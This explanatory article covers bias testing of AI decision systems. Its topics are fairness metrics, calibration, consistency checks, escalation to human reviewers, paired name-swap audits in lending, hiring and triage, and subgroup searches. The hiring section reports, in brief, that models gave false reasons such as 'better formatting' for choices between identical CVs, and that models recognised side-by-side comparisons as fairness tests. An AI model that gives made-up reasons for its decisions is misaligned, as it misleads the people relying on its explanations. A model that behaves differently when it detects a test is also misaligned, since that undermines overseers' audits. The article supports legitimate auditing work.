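# Stress-Testing AI Decision Systems for Bias and Escalating Uncertain Cases to People

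## What is tested, and what the human reviewer is meant to catch

A decision system is software whose output determines or strongly influences what happens to a person. The output may be a score, a label or a recommendation. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, banks to grant loans, welfare agencies to check claims, hospitals to read scans and police forces to match faces.

Organisations that run AI decision systems rely on two safeguards, which catch different mistakes. Stress testing means running the system on deliberately varied, rare or realistic inputs to find failures that ordinary accuracy tests miss, including bias that nobody predicted. Escalation means passing a case to a person when the system's output is uncertain or inconsistent.

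### One lender, 10,000 applications

The lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month. Each applicant submits their income, debts, work history and a short paragraph on what the money is for. From this, the lender's software computes a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. It approves applicants who score at or above a threshold, here 0.5. This threshold is appropriate if a bad loan costs the lender as much as wrongly refusing a customer. A lender that loses more from one of these mistakes would move the threshold.

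Applicants belong to two groups, A and B, which could stand for sexes, ethnic groups or age bands.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Would repay | 4,200 | 2,400 |
| Approved | 4,200 (70%) | 2,200 (55%) |
| Would repay, but refused | 420 (10% of those who would repay) | 480 (20%) |
| Would default, but approved | 420 (23% of those who would default) | 280 (17.5%) |

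The system makes 1,600 mistakes, so it is 84% accurate. An ordinary accuracy test reports only that number, which can hide a lot. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. RisCanvi was right about 71.5% of the people released in 2019, but it missed 84% of those who reoffended. Only 29% of the group reoffended, so a tool that never predicted reoffending would have been right about 71% of them.

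One row of the lender's table is known only because the example is invented. A real lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate that row.

### Three things called bias

"Bias" can mean that the system treats otherwise identical people differently. For example, a lending system might approve one application and refuse another that differs only in the applicant's name. People do this too. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) cites studies in which human recruiters called back applicants with white-sounding names more often than applicants with the same CV and African-American names.

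Bias can also mean different selection rates. The lender approves 70% of group A and 55% of group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the impact ratio, 0.79. As a rule of thumb, US employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though Kaya and Bogers caution that the rule comes from American practice and may not suit other places.

It can also mean different error rates. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender turns away 10% of group A and 20% of group B. A standard called equalized odds requires every group to have the same rate of wrongful refusals and the same rate of wrongful approvals.

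A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the lender changed its system so that group B had the same error rates as group A, it would approve about 63% of group B, still short of 70%, because in this example a smaller share of group B would repay. Closing the remaining gap would make the error rates unequal again. A formula that never receives the applicant's name or group will treat otherwise identical people the same, but it can still produce both of the other gaps if it uses, say, postcode. A claim that a system was tested for bias therefore means little unless it specifies which bias.

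In April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, removed the "effects test" from its rules on credit discrimination and stated that the underlying statute creates no liability for unequal outcomes alone, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress, gives July 21 as the effective date. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change on October 29. Mortgage lenders still face claims based on unequal outcomes alone under the Fair Housing Act, and some states keep their own rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the largest effects outside mortgage lending, in areas such as unsecured consumer credit, which is the invented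 lender's business.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the estimated probability that a system's decision is right, either reported by the system or computed by an engineer from its outputs. In the lender's case, it is calculated from the applicant's score. An applicant with a score of 0.93 is approved with 93% confidence, and one with a score of 0.10 is refused with 90% confidence. An applicant with a score of 0.52 is also approved, but with only 52% confidence.

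These percentages are useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that 90% of the decisions it rates 90% sure are right. Even a perfectly calibrated system can be useless. In the example, 66% of all applicants would repay, so a system that gave everyone a score of 0.66 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling applicants apart. Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration within a group. Suppose a system rates 1,000 decisions 90% sure, 600 for group A and 400 for group B. If 564 of the decisions for group A (94%) and 336 of those for group B (84%) are right, the total is 900, and the system looks perfectly calibrated overall.

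The lender can then set an escalation threshold based on confidence. Suppose it sends a loan officer every case below 70% confidence, meaning every score between 0.3 and 0.7, and these cases total 2,000 applications a month. The system decides the other 8,000 alone, so its coverage is 80%.

### Consistency under rerunning, rewording and retraining

Consistency, a separate quantity, is the degree to which the system makes the same decision on the same case when something that should not matter changes, such as the run, the wording or the training data.

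Rerunning means submitting the same input again. A fixed formula returns the same score every time, but a language model may not, because it often chooses its words partly at random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a model called Jev that judged the same chemistry answers five times. About 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these were close calls, with an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

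In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) asked three language models to pick genes from a fixed table of statistical results, ten times per prompt. Repeating a prompt produced almost the same list each time. Riasat then compared two wordings of one request and measured the overlap between the resulting lists, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.00, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 and Gemini 3 scored 0.08. Repeating either prompt on its own would not have revealed these differences. Some of the differences may be a fair response to a changed instruction, since one version stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect.

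Retraining means building the model again from a different sample of the same past records. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 simple models this way on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. For one person all 100 models gave the same answer. For another they split down the middle, so that the prediction depended on which model somebody happened to deploy. The measure that Cooper and colleagues propose, self-consistency, is the probability that two such models agree about a given person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models refuse an applicant and $B_1$ approve, it equals

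$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

With 100 models, a unanimous verdict gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.82 and an even split gives just under 0.5, the floor.

The frequency of even splits varies a great deal. With a more flexible type of model on the same COMPAS data, Cooper and colleagues found nearly a quarter of people at about 0.5. Singh and Castillo studied a related question in the Catalan prisons, measuring how far 78 models of similar accuracy agreed. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and disagreement was concentrated near the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra conditions they imposed, such as similar error rates across groups, may have left less room for the models to differ.

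A system can pass one of these checks and fail another because each tests for a different source of variation. Rerunning the system on the same input shows whether its output varies at random. Rewording the input shows whether the output depends on phrasing, which is impossible for a formula that takes only numbers. Retraining shows whether the output depends on which examples happened to be in the training sample, and a numerical formula may still depend heavily on those.

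Consistency also does not establish calibration. Testing calibration means comparing the system's predictions with actual outcomes, while testing consistency only means comparing them with each other or with those of near copies of the system. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) explains that disagreement between models shows a prediction could have been different, but not whether it is correct.

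### What escalation cannot catch

Testing checks for patterns across many cases. One refusal in group B is no evidence of unequal selection rates, but 1,800 refusals out of 4,000 might be. A bad test result leads to a change to the system or its withdrawal, whereas escalation handles one case at a time and leads to a decision for one applicant.

Now suppose the lender escalates on inconsistency instead of low confidence. It trains 100 versions of its model and sends a case to the loan officer whenever the versions disagree too much, which again picks out 2,000 applications. Every case falls into one of four cells.

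| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent (8,000) | 7,200: the system decides, correctly | 800: the system decides, and no reviewer looks |
| Inconsistent (2,000) | 1,200: the reviewer should leave the decision alone | 800: the reviewer has a chance to correct it |

Escalation is worthwhile in the bottom row, where 40% of decisions are wrong, compared with 10% in the top row. These figures are invented but realistic. Cooper and colleagues had their system predict income from census data and abstain whenever self-consistency fell below 0.75. Close to 40% of its answers on the abstained cases would have been wrong, compared with 8% on the rest.

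Even a loan officer who never erred could only cut the lender's mistakes from 1,600 to 800, because the 800 in the top right cell never reach the officer. Suppose 300 of those are applicants who took parental leave, which the system counts as unemployment. Rerunning their applications gives the same result, and retraining on the same records reproduces the mistake. Because all 100 versions of the system refuse these applicants, the trigger never sends their cases to the officer. A stress test that compared applicants with and without parental leave could find the pattern in an afternoon, but someone would have to think of running it.

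Errors of this kind are easy to find in real models. In one of Riasat's tasks, each of the three language models returned its own gene list unchanged on every run. One list matched the correct answer exactly, one overlapped with it by 0.14 and one didn't overlap at all. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), several models answered bias-test questions 20 times each, and every model got at least one question wrong all 20 times. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such cases self-consistent errors, and tried to detect them by measuring how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between runs, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

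Inconsistency can still be a useful signal of error on average. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a result that the rate of disagreement between independently trained models roughly equals their error rate, so a system whose copies disagree more often probably makes more errors. But this result is about overall rates, so it doesn't help an applicant when every copy is wrong about them.

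### Where the person stands

Which cases reach a reviewer also affects what they can catch. The term "human in the loop" obscures this because it is used for nearly opposite roles. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses it for an arrangement in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. Kaya and Bogers use it for recruiters at a Danish job portal who choose which candidates to contact themselves, with AI recommendations available.

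Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a cleaner test, which asks whether a decision would be made if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a gate. If the process would continue but the person could stop or change it, the person is a switch. Someone whose signature is required is therefore a gate, even if signing has become routine, while someone with a fixed time in which to veto a decision is a switch.

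By that test, the lender can use its loan officers in three ways. The first is to have them decide every case with the system's score as advice, which makes them gates for all 10,000 applications. At ten minutes each, this takes about 1,670 hours a month, or ten full-time staff. Only this arrangement has a person review the 800 consistent errors before the decisions take effect, and it helps only if the officers overrule scores that are confident but wrong.

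They can decide escalated cases alone: 2,000 applications, two staff, and no sight of the rest.

Reviewers can also act as switches, monitoring the system and intervening when needed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks this job into watching the system, deciding whether something is wrong and intervening, for example by overriding an output or halting the system. An officer who watches decisions arrive can stop one before it takes effect. A weekly log comes too late for that week's applicants, but it shows many cases side by side, so the officer who reads it is the most likely of these reviewers to notice that the system keeps refusing parents returning from leave. One person may hold several of these roles. An officer may rule on escalated cases on Monday and read the log on Friday, though reading the log is closer to testing than to review.

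## Controlled tests that change one detail of the input

A paired-input test checks whether a system treats otherwise identical people differently. The tester gives the system two inputs that differ in one detail and compares the outputs. Testers have to make these pairs themselves because no two real applicants differ in only one detail.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads the whole application, including the name. To test the model for ethnic bias, an engineer chooses a signal of ethnicity, such as names common in group A or group B. The engineer swaps the name on an application, leaves everything else unchanged, and runs both versions through the model with the same instructions and settings. One pair shows very little, because the model's output for that applicant might have varied even without the swap. The engineer therefore repeats the swap on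 thousands of applications, using many different names, and compares the two sets of outputs. A test for parental leave would change one line of the work history instead of the name.

Changing one detail while holding everything else fixed is difficult. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran paired tests in hiring, lending and medical triage. In one part of the experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But in that part the Black and White names were on different applications, and the applications with Black names were weaker. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

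Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) recount in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* The gap in callback rates was about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 Kline, Rose and Walters did the same with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points between applications to the same employer for the same type of job.

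Software engineers came to a similar design because often nobody knows the correct output for a given input. They can still check how two outputs compare. For example, raising an applicant's income and changing nothing else should never lower a credit score. CheckList, a toolkit that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, made such checks routine for software that processes language. In one type of check, the tester edits something irrelevant, like a person's name, and the output must stay the same. In another, the tester adds something relevant, and the output must move in the right direction.

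### Three measures of the difference

Suppose the engineer tests four applications with group A names, then swaps in group B names. The model approves an applicant when its probability of answering "approve" is above 0.5.

| Applicant | Probability of approval, A name | Probability of approval, B name | Decision | Divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | approved both times | 0.021 | −1.21 |
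| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | approved both times | 0.008 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | approved, then refused | 0.007 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | refused, then approved | 0.007 | +0.40 |

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the decision changes. With $y_i$ for the decision on the original application and $y_i'$ for the decision on the edited one,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,y_i \neq y_i'\,]$$

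which here is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Applicant 1 doesn't count towards it, although the new name tripled that applicant's probability of refusal, from 5% to 15%. The drop from 95% to 85% never crosses the threshold, so the flip rate misses it.

A divergence compares the probabilities themselves. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, and measures how far each lies from their average, $M$:

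$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers, here "approve" and "refuse". The result is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when one makes "approve" certain and the other makes "refuse" certain. By this measure, applicant 1 had the largest change of the four, about three times that of either applicant whose decision flipped.

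Neither measure shows which group the edit hurt. For that the engineer can use a regression with a sign:

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of approval, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The indicator $d_i$ is +1 when the edit goes from an A name to a B name and −1 when it goes the other way, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the edit's direction does not explain. All four edits in the table go from A to B, so the estimate of $\beta$ is the average of the last column, −0.41. A group B name cuts the odds of approval by about a third. The two flips cancelled out, so comparing approval rates would have shown no difference.

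Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, and then the engineer has only decisions to work with. These can still carry a sign. Gao and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. In 953 pairs it advanced only the candidate with the White name and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The flip rate is therefore 5.8%, but most of those flips offset one another, leaving a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White names. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, it computes

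$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

which comes to about 186 here. If names made no difference, a value above 11 would turn up about once in a thousand tries.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a version of the DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, excluding those where the patient's gender was clinically relevant. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped every gendered term in a question, and 14.1% of the time when they left gender alone and paraphrased a single sentence. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27), so a tester who ran only the gender swap might wrongly report that gender sways one diagnosis in seven.

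The argument behind this comparison comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. A tester can change a patient's gender in a prompt only by changing words, for example by replacing the pronouns, stating the gender outright, or using a different first name. Each of these also alters the vocabulary and length of the text, so an experiment on gender measures the combined effect of the attribute and its wording. This would not matter if every wording of the same change had the same effect, an assumption that statisticians call treatment variation irrelevance. The assumption fails for language models because their outputs depend on phrasing, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the wording.

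Yang and colleagues compare the targeted edit with a baseline edit, a harmless rewording, to test whether the targeted edit changes the outputs more. They don't try to separate the two parts of the bundle.

The targeted edit and the paraphrase it is compared with should change a similar share of the text. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers on whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. Unequal edits would therefore make a one-word gender swap look harmless next to a heavy paraphrase, or a long insertion look alarming next to a light one. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the targeted edit changed in each case and instructed another model, GPT-5.2, to paraphrase the same share of the original. GPT-5.2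 had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that share. If it failed, they kept the closest attempt that did not exceed it. In one case, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat" intense ache to a "fairly" intense one.

Each case has two divergence values, one for the targeted edit and one for the paraphrase, and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether the first is larger on average. A flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so testing it requires a bootstrap. Each repetition draws as many cases as the dataset contains, at random with replacement, keeps each case's two edits together, and recomputes the difference between the flip rates. The p-value is the share of 1,000 repetitions in which the targeted edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

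Some effects remain after accounting for the paraphrase baseline. A larger DeepSeek model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its MedQA answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The difference of 1.4 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.038), though far smaller than the raw 7.4%.

### MedPerturb with and without a baseline

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) rewrote 200 clinical texts to make the 800 in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the patient sound unsure ("maybe", "sort of") or more expressive ("wow", "really"), or turned the case into a dialogue or a summary. Four models and 36 medical students decided whether each patient could manage at home, should come in for a visit, and needed resources such as a lab test. The researchers measured stability with mutual information, which is high when the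 decision on the original predicts the decision on the edited version. It was higher for the students on nearly every comparison of gender and style, and the researchers concluded that these edits influence models more than they influence people. However, they did not compare the edits with a harmless rewording, so the difference may partly reflect how models respond to any change in wording.

Yang and colleagues added paraphrases intended to match the edits in length as a comparison when they reran the gender and style edits on 100 cases with two Llama models. They asked the same three questions and applied five measures, for a total of 120 tests. Because so many tests would produce false alarms at the usual 5% significance threshold, they divided the threshold by 12, the number of tests for each measure and model. Five results met the stricter threshold, all for the expressive style on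 the smaller model, and none for gender. These five results reflect only two effects, on the home-care and visit questions, which several measures detected. The long expressive rewrites were also hard to match in length, and paraphrases that were too short made the style edit look somewhat stronger than it was.

Easier baselines would have made many more effects count as bias. When Yang and colleagues compared the edits with adding one irrelevant sentence about a family member coming to the appointment, both styles had significant effects on several questions. But the style edits typically changed more than half the tokens in the case, so the comparison was uneven. They also compared the edits with ten reruns of the unchanged prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more variation than the reruns did, but 12 of those 14 differences disappeared against the matched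 paraphrase. The two tests use different statistics, so the baseline may not account for the whole drop.

The method can detect a large gender effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Adding a year to the patient's age had no more effect than paraphrasing on four of the five measures, and the fifth was borderline. But those are easy cases, and the missing gender effect doesn't rule out a modest bias, which the test could miss with 100 patients and a strict threshold. On the resources question, the smaller model said yes to 99 of the 100 original cases, which left the flip rate and mutual information almost nothing to detect. Paraphrases can also slightly change the meaning of a clinical text, which makes a gender effect harder to distinguish from the effect of paraphrasing.

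These tests also have a logical flaw, because they compare how much the answers change and ignore the direction. Suppose a gender swap moves ten patients towards less care, while a paraphrase moves five towards less care and five towards more. The flip rates are identical, but only the gender swap leaves the group worse off overall. This matters for another re-analysis, of DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. Changing the person from White to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable answer by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios, yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts survived comparison with the paraphrase baseline. There is no obvious reason for a paraphrase to push 70 answers the same way, so this result is weaker evidence against bias than it seems.

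Yang and colleagues found bias where they tested the direction of changes. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, far more than chance would explain. The flip rate on the larger model was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline, because the models gave most answers with such high confidence that a shift of 0.5 seldom changed one. In hiring, nearly all the decisions changed by such a bias would involve applicants near the threshold, so an employer who used the model only on clear cases might never notice it.

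### Large tests in medicine

The best-known test of this kind in medicine, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended scans such as CT or MRI more often for patients described as high-income, and recommended no further testing more often for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ subgroups about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

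Omar and colleagues compared each group with a reference group rather than with a neutral rewording. The labels can partly make up for this by serving as controls for one another. "High-income" and "low-income" are nearly the same edit, so general sensitivity to wording would not explain why one leads to more scans and the other to fewer. A sixfold difference is also hard to explain by phrasing.

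*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) focused on gender. The study built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department, swapping the patient's gender and first name, and had five models assign an urgency level from 1 to 5. With four prompt styles, this came to 374,275 evaluations. The flip rate ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super. As a baseline, the study reran the same input, which changed the answer only 0.4% of the time. That baseline is probably too low, because many of the MedPerturb effects exceeded the variation between reruns but not the variation between paraphrases.

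The direction of the flips is more informative than their rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the female version as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version, a tilt that random sensitivity to wording wouldn't produce. Nemotron flipped most often, but almost equally in both directions, with a slight tilt against men. Nemotron is therefore the less reliable model and DeepSeek the more biased one, which a ranking by flip rate would have hidden. Young and Matthews also tested changing the gender without the name. In DeepSeek, this produced a tilt of 1.57 to 1. In Gemini-3-Flash, the tilt appeared only when the name changed as well.

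Some testers prevent random variation between runs by setting the model to always pick the most likely output. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that uses this setting. The test adds one phrase to a case, for instance about housing or insurance, and compares the result with that of the original case. Each edited case is longer than its original, so some of the difference may come from adding a phrase at all, regardless of its content.

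### Large tests in hiring

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on their 24,024 pairs. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. They used no rewording baseline, but they had less need of one because they drew names at random from a long list for each group and measured a signed gap. Quirks of particular names should therefore mostly average out. Averaging would not remove other differences between the two lists, such as the social class the names suggest.

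Vohra and Ravikiran used the most elaborate controls of these studies. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. As a placebo, they had the models rank sets of candidates whose names all came from one group. They also planted artificial disparities in the results to see how small an effect the analysis could recover. The analysis recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests, and the planted gaps show roughly what size of bias this null result excludes. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect in the rankings.

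In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed much more than a name. They turned each of 2,484 anonymous CVs into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and planned about 1.49 million requests to five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the models gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

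But the male and female versions also described the candidate differently. In one pair, the woman was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". A recruiter might reasonably pay those two people different salaries. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 CVs in which they varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role and in one of four in the HR expert role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. They also included a small baseline of repeated prompts, but the second experiment does more to explain the result because it separates the effect of the name, title and pronouns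 from that of the descriptions.

### Whether the model picks the better candidate

A model has a flip rate of zero if it rejects every applicant, or if it ignores the CV and ranks people by application date. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* by adding pairs in which the output should change.

Researchers collected 186 job advertisements and had a language model write a CV for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of those qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three of the employer's preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. The stronger candidate has every qualification the weaker one has and at least one more, so the right answer doesn't depend on how anyone weighs a degree against experience. For a third kind of pair, they reworded a CV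 without changing its qualifications and gave the two versions different signals of race and gender. Because these candidates are equally qualified, the right response is to decline to choose.

The table gives the share of unequal pairs in which a model chose the better candidate. The ranges reflect whether Claude or Gemini wrote the CVs. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
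|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. When a model failed, it usually declined to choose instead of picking the weaker candidate. The median model declined in 93% of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception and picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

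Llama 3.3 70B's results show why a test should include both equally and unequally qualified pairs. Given equally qualified software engineers with different demographic signals, it correctly declined to choose 96% of the time, among the best results in the study. On real CVs from a Reddit forum, which Castleman and colleagues edited in the same way, it declined 98% of the time. But when the candidates in the real CVs were unequal, it picked the better one only 43% of the time. It treated equal candidates equally partly because it so often failed to detect any difference between candidates, so a fairness test without the unequal pairs would have ranked it above better screeners.

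When models did choose between equal candidates, their choices were not always neutral. When an award or membership openly stated the candidate's group, a White man won 14% of the time, against an average of 24% for the other groups. The models also sometimes gave false reasons for their choices, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs looked alike.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in real hiring. Few real applicants have every qualification a rival has plus one more, and the models' accuracy was about 9 points lower on the real CVs than on the synthetic ones.

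### Limits of paired tests

A name is an imperfect signal of a group. As Keita and colleagues note, it also conveys education, income and citizenship, so a gap in results between two lists of names may partly reflect social class. Models can also miss the signal. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a full profile, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, the Native American versions 48% of the time and the White versions 8%, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. For those models, comparing Black and White candidates was closer to comparing Black candidates with candidates of no stated race. A null result may therefore mean that the model is fair or that it failed to detect the cue.

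In medicine, the attribute being changed may be clinically relevant. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 who were in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men the same age. A model that rates a 45-year-old woman with chest pain as more urgent than an otherwise identical man may be using that fact well, but the difference would count as an error in a flip rate. Testers try to avoid this by dropping cases where sex is plainly relevant, such as pregnancy, but someone has to decide which cases those are. Yang and colleagues state that their method measures a model's sensitivity to the attribute and doesn't determine whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

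A result also applies only to the set-up that produced it. When Young and Matthews told their five models to reason step by step before answering, the flip rate rose in four. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always identified side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as fairness tests, which is one reason to place edits in realistic material.

A system can treat matched pairs equally and still produce very unequal results for groups, as the lender's original formula did, even though it did not take a name as input. Young and Matthews found the reverse in DeepSeek-V3.1. It treated women less favorably than men in matched pairs, yet its urgency ratings were almost equally well calibrated for both when checked against later hospital admissions.

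## Searching for bias that nobody predicted

A paired-input test would show that the lender's system refuses parents returning from leave, but only if somebody thought to run it. A system can also pass a separate test for each attribute on a long list and still mistreat people who have two of those attributes. Software can widen the search by checking every group that the records can define.

### Thousands of subgroups

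Suppose the lender records five attributes of each applicant (age band, ethnic group, region, family status and type of work), and each has four possible values. A subgroup can specify any of these attributes and leave the rest open, as in "applicants under 30" or "divorced applicants under 30 in the north". Each attribute can therefore be set to one of its four values or to "any", which makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Excluding the one that covers all applicants leaves 3,124 subgroups.

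The engineer compares each subgroup's approval rate with the overall rate of 64% and flags any gap that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. Even if the system has no bias, this test will falsely flag about 5% of the subgroups, or about 156.

The simplest remedy, which Yang and colleagues used, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). The threshold for each subgroup becomes 0.000016, and the chance of even one false alarm in the whole search is at most 5%. But a gap must now exceed about 4.3 standard errors (the typical size of a chance gap) instead of 2, and no gap in the smallest subgroups can be that large. The 1,024 subgroups that fix all five attributes contain about ten applicants each. Even if the lender refused all ten in one subgroup, the probability of that happening by chance would be $0.36^{10}$, about 0.00004, which is still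 above the threshold.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates this limit for a single test. For each group size and overall refusal rate, it gives the smallest share of refusals that would count as evidence of bias. The limit also matters when training bias out of a system. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that training methods which ignore it waste effort evening out random noise between tiny subgroups. The method it proposes instead penalises only the part of a gap that sampling variation can't explain, but was tested on at most a few hundred subgroups.

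The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to subgroups, tolerates some false alarms but limits their share. The engineer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The engineer then flags the first $k$ subgroups. With 3,124 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the twentieth subgroup on the list needs a p-value of at most 0.00032, a threshold twenty times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, no more than 5% of the flags should be false. This error rate works well if somebody will investigate each flag, but poorly if a single flag will end up in a lawsuit. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, but the lender's subgroups overlap in complicated ways. The simulations in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) avoid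 this problem by using 26 groups with no members in common.

### Training a model to find the worst subgroup

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population split evenly by race and by sex, and a system that approves only Black men and white women. The system approves half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people, so it looks fair when checked by race or by sex alone, but it refuses every Black woman and every white man. They called this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

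Their measure of unfairness weights each gap by the size of the subgroup. A system satisfies it if, for every subgroup $g$ in some chosen family,

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma$$

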